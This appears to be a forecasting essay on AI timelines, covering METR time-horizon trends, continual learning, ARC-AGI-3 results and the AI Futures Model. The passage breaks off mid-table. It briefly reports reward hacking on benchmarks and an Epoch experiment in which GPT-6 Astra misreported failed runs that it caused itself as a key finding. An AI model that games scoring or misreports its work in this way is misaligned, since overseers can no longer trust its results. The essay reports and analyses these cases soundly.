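Part of that speed comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old set, compared with 131 days on the new one, for which METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days. The new set lowered the task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured growth between them faster. METR considered the new tasks an improvement, but thought they probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

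Still, other fits also show a speed-up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR published results on a new set of longer tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a week of work.

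### From twelve hours to a working year

To turn the trend into dates, a forecaster needs a starting point. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, as about 12 hours. The number of doublings needed to reach a longer task is

doublings = log₂(target length / 12 hours)

A work-month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the dates:

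| Target | At 89 days per doubling | At 131 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| Work-year | Late 2027 | Late 2028 | Early 2030 |

The starting point is less certain than these dates suggest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Every date in the 131-day column would be about five months later if the true figure was 5.3 hours, and almost eleven months earlier if it was 66.

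The November result, a horizon of about a working week, is close to what the 131-day trend predicts, which is 40 hours in late September 2026. METR had changed the tasks by then, so some of the agreement may be luck. Cotra, who works at METR, had expected slower progress. In January 2026, her median guess was 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought this was much too conservative.

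Even if the dates in the table are right, an AI with a work-year horizon would succeed only half the time at well-specified software tasks that take a person a year. It might still be unable to do a programming job for a year, since most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has written down. METR's timings also come from people who are new to a project, such as freelancers or recent hires, and someone who knows the code could be much quicker. The dates are therefore not forecasts for the automated coder (AC), although the AI Futures Project has used time horizons to help estimate when AC will arrive.

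### Whether the trend is faster than exponential

Some aggressive forecasters think it is too cautious to assume that the doubling time for task length will stay constant. They argue that someone who can run a one-year project already has nearly all the skills needed for a two-year project, such as planning, noticing mistakes and changing course. If the same is true of AI, each doubling should be easier than the last. There is no obvious limit to the length of project a capable person can eventually finish, so an AI that matched people in this respect would have an infinite time horizon. A curve with shrinking doubling times can reach an infinite horizon at a finite date, which an exponential curve cannot do.

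If the next doubling took 131 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would reach a work-month in spring 2027 and a work-year in early 2028. Infinitely many doublings would take 131 / 0.1 = 1,310 days, so the horizon would become infinite in September 2029. That date is only an illustration, but it shows how much a forecast depends on a 10% change that would be hard to detect in a few years of noisy data.

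The shrinking doubling times since 2019 fit this argument, as does some of what agents have done outside METR's tests. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a very large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. Their work was imperfect but better than expected from their measured horizons. The feedback loop in AI research could shorten the doublings further. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were basing their earlier dates on evidence of that loop in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

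In its first study, METR tested for a faster-than-exponential trend and didn't find one. An exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Most of the recent speed-up came after that period, so the trend could still be faster than exponential.

A temporary boost could also explain the speed-up. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and links the increase to companies devoting a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. That share can't grow forever, so the post predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. If the November figure of 3.6 months per doubling is right, growth was still tenfold a year at that point, so the slowdown had not yet begun.

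Another possibility is that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of length. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with far less improvement than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

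This probably exaggerated progress around 2024, when the leading models were passing through the easy stretch, but it can't explain the speed since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. That is a doubling roughly every 100 days, all above the easy stretch. Two models with wide error bars can't establish a trend, and the faster pace looks real to me only in the sense that it also appears in the data above 30 minutes.

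### Few long tasks, and estimated times

METR's measurements are least reliable for long tasks, which matter most to forecasters. Time Horizon 1.1 contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable, and Opus 4.6 was already close to that limit.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only six tasks in the range from two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could raise its model's horizon by training it on such contests, even if the model got no better at anything else. METR's additional tasks have reduced the uncertainty somewhat. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate on the old set and 2.3 times on the new one.

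*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the task lengths are wrong by the same factor, the whole trend line shifts up or down but its slope stays the same.

The horizons themselves are less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short, which would move the dates above by about five months at 131 days per doubling. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The slope could still be biased if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

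An AI can also pass a test without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR searches for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several people review them before METR changes any scores. When it built Time Horizon 1.1, METR also revised or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. These checks should remove the obvious cases, though a subtle cheat in a very long run could still get through.

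### Clean tests and messy jobs

METR accepts that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. In its first study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance fell substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test, since a program can pass every test and still be unacceptable to any colleague.

Aggressive forecasters reply that messy work may be following the same trend from a lower starting point. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differed widely. If the horizon for messy work is twenty times shorter, it is 4.3 doublings behind, or only about a year and a half at 131 days per doubling. The objection is much stronger if that horizon is also growing more slowly.

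A similar argument applies to reliability. Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, and horizons at 80% reliability are much shorter than at 50%. METR replies that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so requiring higher reliability delays the forecast dates without changing the trend. For GPT-5 the gap was about two and a half doublings, or less than a year of progress at the trend rate. But the first published figures for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and about an hour at 80%, a gap of nearly four doublings. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting soon afterwards, so the exact gap is uncertain.

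The 80% figures also count against the steep curve in *AI 2027*. In the LessWrong thread, a user called β-redex noted that the curve reached four hours at 80% by the end of 2025, when GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached only about an hour the following February.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest case that task horizons are growing more slowly for messy work. He compares projected horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected horizon for the leading models on September 1, 2026 was 26.7 hours at 80% success. He calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's real-world horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing the same models on both measures reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the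 projections implied.

The 26.7 hours comes from Naam's projection, not a METR measurement. The projection converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, so any error in the conversion affects the ratios. Critics also objected that some tasks in the company data may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks staff hand over were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon would look very short.

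At around 50% success, the gap is smaller but still large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, less than a tenth of the working week in METR's tests. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the figure doesn't describe all their work. Even so, it is good evidence that a horizon on clean tasks greatly overstates what an agent can do in a real research job.

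### METR's November 2026 update

METR's own researchers now say they are struggling to keep their measurements up to date. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

One difficulty is that METR needed longer tasks as AI improved. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Longer tasks are expensive to test on people because one attempt can take a skilled professional weeks. Cotra doubted in March that her colleagues could create enough similar tasks to measure the best agents through the end of the year. The November update added tasks with much longer estimated times, so it relies even more on estimates.

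The other difficulty is work that a computer can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing a good evaluation is part of AI research, so the first result is directly relevant to how soon AI could replace researchers.

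The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Aggressive forecasters can cite the update's finding of rapid growth on checkable tasks, and conservatives can reply that a model able to finish a week of programming still couldn't propose one useful test.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on the work its own staff do. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job with AI, but it failed every task. Epoch then expanded the experiment, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

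*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores AI models on each task against a list of requirements that Epoch would also expect a human employee to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

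A score of 65% may overstate how close AI is to automating the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. A competent researcher would have noticed this mistake, which nobody could have detected from the agent's report alone.

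The next round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it risky to let them check their own work. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

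The two leading models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. The index therefore misses much of what makes a model useful for that work.

Eleven tasks from one research organisation can't represent the whole economy, and the test has no measure of task length that can be compared directly with METR's. But it shows how progress on real work can look sudden to an employer. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Until a model is that reliable, someone still has to find and fix its mistakes, so an improvement from 65% to 82% may save less time than the last few points before 100%.

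## From agents to systems that learn on the job

If a new employee handed in work with the faults that Epoch found, a manager would point them out, and the employee would probably correct most of them within a few months. A language model can respond to the same corrections, but it usually loses them when the conversation ends. Conservative forecasters see this as a major reason AI will take a long time to replace whole jobs. Aggressive forecasters reply that better memory will mostly make up for this weakness, or that AI will take over AI research first and then solve the problem itself.

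### Two loops of learning

*Meta-learning* means learning how to learn. It works as two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a system adapts to a single new task from a few examples. The outer loop runs through a great many tasks and adjusts the system so that it adapts better next time. If θ stands for everything the outer loop can adjust, the aim is to find the θ that minimises

average over tasks of (error on new cases, after adapting from θ to a few examples)

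Because the error counts only new cases, memorising old answers doesn't help much. The best θ is a good starting point for learning.

In a large language model, pretraining acts as the outer loop. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*) that a model learning to predict internet text picks up knowledge and, separately, develops general methods for spotting and continuing patterns. It later uses those methods in an inner loop, *in-context learning*.

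Suppose a shop manager gives a model six customer emails, each labelled with a category the shop invented, and asks for the category of a seventh. The model can often answer correctly, even though those categories weren't in its training data and its weights haven't changed. The examples affect the answer because they are in the model's *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time, but a new conversation starts without them.

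The two loops also store information very differently. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay by Patel, uses Meta's Llama 3 70B as an example. This model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights therefore hold

70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

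When the model runs, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much as its weights store per token of training data. Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. This difference is why a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its context.

### Why new learning can erase old skills

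Continual learning means improving from experience after deployment, and retaining those improvements, without losing old skills. The most direct approach is to keep training the weights while the system is in use. But many skills share the same weights, so correcting one skill can damage others, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

A toy model with two weights shows how it happens. The model calculates

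output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

It already outputs 1 for the input (1, 0), using the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. It is then trained on one new example, in which the input (1, 1) should produce 3. The current output is 1, so it needs to rise by 2. Because both inputs are 1, ordinary training raises each weight by the same amount, to w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The new answer is correct, but the old input (1, 0) now produces 2 instead of 1.

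Weights of 1 and 2 would have given the right answer to both, so the model could have learned both skills. But training on the new lesson alone did nothing to preserve the old one.

Developers can reduce the damage by training on a large batch of varied examples. The coding tool Cursor does this with Tab, its autocomplete model, which learns from more than 400 million requests a day. Tab learns the same thing from every user, namely which edits programmers accept. But an assistant that has to learn how one company works gets far fewer examples, and they arrive one at a time.

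Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers forgetting "totally curable". In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, propose giving every weight its own step size, which controls how far each correction moves that weight. An outer loop would learn the step sizes. In the toy model, a step size near zero for w₁ would protect the old skill and put almost the whole correction into w₂.

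Long training also gradually uses up the variety in a neural network's random starting weights, which makes further learning harder. Sutton's group addresses this with *continual backpropagation*, which keeps adding a few new units with random weights. Ordinary training then tests whether they are useful. Javed doubts that developers could simply apply these methods to an existing language model, and thinks they would have to train a new one from scratch so that it learned how to learn while acquiring its knowledge.

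### An assistant in its first week and its sixth month

Patel's standard for learning on the job is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands a channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. In a hypothetical example, a small interview channel uses an AI assistant to choose short clips from long recordings. The assistant reads the style guide and every old transcript within minutes. In the first week, its clips are competent but dull. The producer rejects one because it gives away the end of a story and another because the guest sounds bored.

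If the assistant has only notes and a long context window, it writes both reasons down. By the sixth month it has hundreds of notes and rarely repeats a mistake that someone has explained. But it is still the same model it was in the first week, with more notes to read. When the producer loves a clip that gives away the ending, the assistant can record the exception without understanding why the clip worked.

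A model could instead keep all six months in its context, but that would take an enormous amount of memory. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, and Patel estimates that an hour of video takes up a million tokens, which makes a billion tokens in total. At 320 kilobytes per token, they would need 320 terabytes, more than 2,000 times the size of Llama 3 70B. Newer designs can compress this memory or use only parts of it at a time, so the memory needed could be much lower.

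With lasting learning, the producer's corrections change the assistant's weights. By the sixth month, it chooses good clips without looking up a rule, even for a type of guest it hasn't seen. But it might have become worse at writing captions if it hasn't practised them since the first week.

The channel would need its own version of at least some weights, which could be expensive. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, explains that AI companies keep costs down by running thousands of requests through the same weights at once. A fully personal model might need over 100 times as much computing power per request. Karpathy suggests changing only a small subset of the weights for each person, which should be much cheaper.

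### The conservative argument

Patel's original case appeared in June 2025 on the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Combined with his later writing and Karpathy's interview, the argument goes as follows:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, learn from failure and improve with practice.
2. Developers can't teach all of this in advance, because it varies between workplaces and from day to day.
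3. Written notes can't preserve most of it between sessions.
4. Current training methods need too many examples to learn it from one person's work.
5. No obvious solution exists, so human-level learning on the job is years away.

Patel based the claim about practice on his own experience. He had spent more than 100 hours building AI tools for his podcast, and rated the models five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts. He thought that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that most useful tasks had a different bottleneck. Agents at the time couldn't match what a software engineer does in three hours, usually because they got confused or planned badly. Agents have since become far better at long programming tasks, so learning on the job may now matter more than it did when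 Greenblatt wrote.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, explains why advance training isn't enough with the example of a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees that this would work for one task, but argues that the biologist's job includes many small judgments like this one, and a custom training programme for each would cost more than it saved.

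Patel also thinks AI companies' behaviour supports his view. They pay for practice environments in which models learn to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which he argues would be pointless if models could soon pick up such skills at work. This evidence is weaker, since teaching a common skill once may be cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but not for the knowledge specific to each company.

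Patel argues against notes by comparing them to teaching the saxophone by letter. A student tries to play once, writes down what went wrong and leaves. The next student reads the notes and tries to play a difficult piece without having touched the instrument. No amount of writing will make this work. The analogy is convincing for physical skills but less so for office work, where people can put much more of what they know into words. Even in programming, though, he found that Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement because its summary had left out the reason for it.

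The claim about training methods has good support. Patel's 2026 essay says that during training, models need about a million times as much data as people do. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues that recent progress has come mostly from more and better data, with little clear improvement in how much models learn from each example. Karpathy adds that people seem to move the day's experience into long-term memory during sleep, and that language models have no equivalent.

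Forecasts of when AI will learn on the job are harder to defend. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. That December he guessed that human-level continual learning would take another five to ten years. Karpathy expected useful AI employees to take about a decade, including time to fix other weaknesses such as poor computer use. He said his estimate was mostly intuition from about 15 years in the field.

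Patel was conservative only about the next few years. Once AI learns on the job, millions of copies could do different work and combine what they learn, which he thought might quickly produce something like superintelligence. He later expected the change to be more gradual, with companies releasing crude versions first and copying one another's improvements.

### The stronger claim from Sutton and LeCun

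Sutton and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think the approach behind current language models is wrong. Sutton objects that the weights stop changing when people start using the model. His *big world hypothesis* is that the world is vastly more complex than any system in it, so even an excellent model will keep meeting things its training did not prepare it for. He estimates that language makes up at most about a quarter of intelligence.

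The Sequoia interviewers replied that some self-driving companies successfully train cars mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers first have to build the simulator and then correct it when it doesn't match real roads. He wants the system to learn its own simulator from experience and correct it. His objection to relying on simulation for everything is fair, but the self-driving example also shows that simulation can achieve a lot in an important field.

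Sutton is sceptical of language models but not of AI arriving soon, so his views support a late date less than they might seem to. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continually. He calls the goal "within reach" and hopes to have much better continual learning within a couple of years.

LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, puts more emphasis on understanding the physical world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn to predict the world in abstract terms, largely by observing it, and then use those predictions to plan. He left Meta to pursue this approach at his own company. If he or Sutton is right, the time horizon trend could continue for years without leading to general intelligence.

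### Memory, retraining and automated research

The simplest reply from aggressive forecasters is that AI doesn't need to update its weights to learn a job. The newsletter Interconnects described Patel's complaint as a systems problem rather than a learning problem. It forecast better management of a user's files and history in 2026, and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. If in-context learning keeps improving, a model might eventually fit six months of work into its context and learn from all of it.

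Another option is frequent retraining, like Agent-2's daily updates in *AI 2027*. In a reply to Patel's June 2025 post, Kokotajlo imagined companies retraining weekly at first and using more and more data from real work. He gave even odds of flexible continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's forecast, because he expected automated coding to speed up the research.

Greenblatt argued that reinforcement learning could already work much like human practice, with the AI using a colleague's feedback or its own judgment of the result as a reward. He thought AI was worse than people at judging its own work and at learning from few examples, but was improving at both. Epoch's finding that models prefer their own work to better human work suggests that they were still seriously weak at judging it in November 2026.

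A newer method, *on-policy self-distillation*, is meant to move what a model learns in context into its weights. At the end of a long session, the model with the full session in its context acts as the teacher, and a copy without it acts as the student. The student attempts a real task, and training moves its predictions at each token closer to the teacher's. The student gets feedback on every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole attempt. The method also doesn't need an automatic test of success. But the student can learn only what the teacher picked up from the session, and once the student makes a mistake, the teacher's feedback on the rest of the attempt becomes less useful.

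Patel also describes a more speculative method in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, learns in a similar way. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human beginner, because it plays dozens of simulated games for each step it takes in the real one. A company, however, is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

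Some people at AI companies expected continual learning to be solved by now. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that in August 2025 Amodei called it "not as difficult as it seems", and that Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. As late as November 24, 2026, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but still couldn't be his video editor. His podcast is only one workplace, but this suggests Douglas's prediction was too early.

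The most important reply from aggressive forecasters is that AI may be able to do AI research without learning on the job. In December 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI. He has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, offers many results that a computer can check quickly, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. A system good at this work could discover a better way to learn without being able to learn that way itself.

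Patel still thinks that poor learning makes current AI less useful, but he has changed his mind about whether it delays everything else. Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear from this whether he still expects a decade of work.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of fast learning

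The AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes intelligence from skill, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can make a system very skilled at a familiar task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. His ARC-AGI benchmarks therefore consist of puzzles that the system shouldn't have seen before.

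The first two versions of ARC-AGI used fixed visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, uses small interactive games. Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026* that the games come with no stated rules or goal, so an agent has to find out what its actions do, work out how to win and plan a solution. The score also depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people, so blind trial and error does badly.

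At launch, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game, while leading AI models scored below 1%. Scores then rose very quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports the September results for GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes those for its successor:

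| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The setup, or *harness*, is the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses.

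An earlier experiment shows how much memory matters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and the software compressed older material once the context was full. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. The model's weights did not change, so the improvement came from better use of in-context learning.

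Constantin's title gives the harness too much credit. A harness that preserves a model's reasoning doesn't supply the solution, and GPT-6.2 Astra also beat its predecessor on the standard setup. According to ARC Prize, quoted in Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote compact notes on the state of each game, including the positions and lengths of moving parts, and worked out which control produced which change. It did better than people on 96% of levels.

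These results are strong evidence for the aggressive view of in-context learning. In 2025, Karpathy said agents were poor at tasks unlike anything on the internet. A year later, agents could learn the rules of unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people, provided they could remember what they had tried.

But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether the learning lasts. A test of continual learning might give a model a hundred games in a row, measure whether practice made it quicker at learning the later ones, and then return to the first to see whether it still played well. Patel's video editor also faces difficulties that the games don't include, such as a producer whose tastes change and an audience whose reaction may take months to become clear. An AI also can't replay a business decision or an election thousands of times to find out which action mattered.

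Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, was impressed by GPT-6 Astra but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Erdil seems to make a similar distinction. Patel reports that Erdil, in his November 2026 conversation with Kokotajlo, expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, within the next year, even though he put full automation more than a decade away.

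## How AI that does AI research would shorten the path

Aggressive forecasts depend heavily on AI taking over AI research. If each system helps build a better one, a weakness such as poor learning on the job may last only until automated researchers find a way around it. The AI Futures Project's dates come largely from a mathematical model of this process, the AI Futures Model. Conservative forecasters accept that automated research would help, but they expect scarce computing power, slow steps and harder problems to limit how much it helps.

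### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets out the December 2025 version, which the group revised in August 2026. The model simulates a leading AI company many times, with different values for the quantities nobody knows. Data support some of these values, and the rest are intuitive guesses. It has three stages:

| Stage | Main inputs | Outputs |
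|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Computing power, human staff, and the share of coding tasks AI can do | Faster experiments, and a date for the automated coder (AC) |
| Automating research taste | Faster experiments, and AI's skill at choosing and interpreting them | More progress per experiment, and a date for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) |
| Feedback loop | Fully automated research, computing power, and the rate at which new ideas get harder to find | The pace of self-improvement, and dates for TED-AI and superintelligence |

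In the first stage, AI can do more coding tasks as effective compute rises, and human programmers concentrate on the rest. The extra coding labour speeds up experiments, but with steeply diminishing returns. Programmers who work in parallel duplicate effort and wait for one another, so at the default setting a hundred times as much coding labour counts as only ten times as much. Each experiment also needs computing power, so even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only by a limited factor. The group is very unsure of that factor and gives it a 90% range of 2 to about 200.

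The second stage adds research taste:

research effort = research taste × experiments completed

In the model, a top researcher gets about four times as much out of each experiment as a median one. At first AI replaces only the weakest human judgment about which experiments to run, so the company's average barely improves. The gains grow once AI overtakes the best researchers. This stage is short if AI's judgment is already good when AC arrives, or if it improves quickly.

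In the third stage, better software gives AI better taste, which leads to better software. But each improvement uses up an idea, and the next idea is harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, every doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even without more chips. This happened in 38% of the December simulations that used Lifland's settings. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, so the loop would slow down if taste were the only thing improving.

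Progress can still be fast in that case, because the company keeps adding chips. Lifland's version gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out how AI could help design and make chips and automate the wider economy.

### titotal's critique and what changed

The model replaced the earlier one that accompanied *AI 2027* and had a serious flaw. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the earlier model's code and reasoning.

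One of the two methods in the AI 2027 timelines forecast extended the trend in time horizons until AI became a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. On that curve, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon became infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. titotal pointed out that even an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The 10% figure was one of the numbers that most affected the model's results, but the forecasters hardly justified it and used the same value in every simulation.

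titotal also found an argument that pointed the wrong way. The forecasters had said that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and took this as support for a faster-than-exponential trend. But shorter delays make progress look faster than it really is. Lifland agreed to remove the argument and to make other corrections, and an updated version in June allowed the 10% to vary. titotal thought that most of the objections still applied.

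The December model changed much more. With median settings, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizons grew faster than exponentially. The new one put it in December 2031. The group broke down the five-year difference:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mainly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | About 2 years |
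| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as an input | About 1 year |

The two-year item came partly from an assumption the group had not noticed. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, because the model did not account for ideas getting harder to find. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before it became a superhuman coder. Better modelling could fix both mistakes without new evidence, and the group said that its modelling changes had moved its views more than the evidence had.

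In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that the team wrote the timelines forecast fairly late, mainly to explain its reasoning. The critique by titotal therefore weakens the model more than the story. Lifland's account also implies that the story's date rested largely on Kokotajlo's judgment, and that the calculations supported that date less than many readers assumed.

The December model still used time horizons to predict when AC would arrive, and by default it still assumed that they would grow faster than exponentially. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa noted that changing the setting for this growth could move the predicted arrival of AC from 2028 to 2049. No one knew what horizon AC would require either, though Lifland's central guess was about 130 years of human work. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, one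 reader argued that a finite system can't have an infinite horizon and that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability might be enough. Kokotajlo replied that using an exponential trend with a lower requirement was reasonable and that the model allowed it.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August 2026, the group added a method that avoids time horizons. *Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the useful quantity is uplift minus 1. The simple version of the method assumes that this quantity doubles at a fixed rate:

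months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

More cautious inputs give a much later date. With an uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of ten months, the quantity has to grow from 0.2 to 19. This takes 6.6 doublings, or about five and a half years. Changing one input at a time shows where the difference comes from:

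| Case | Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
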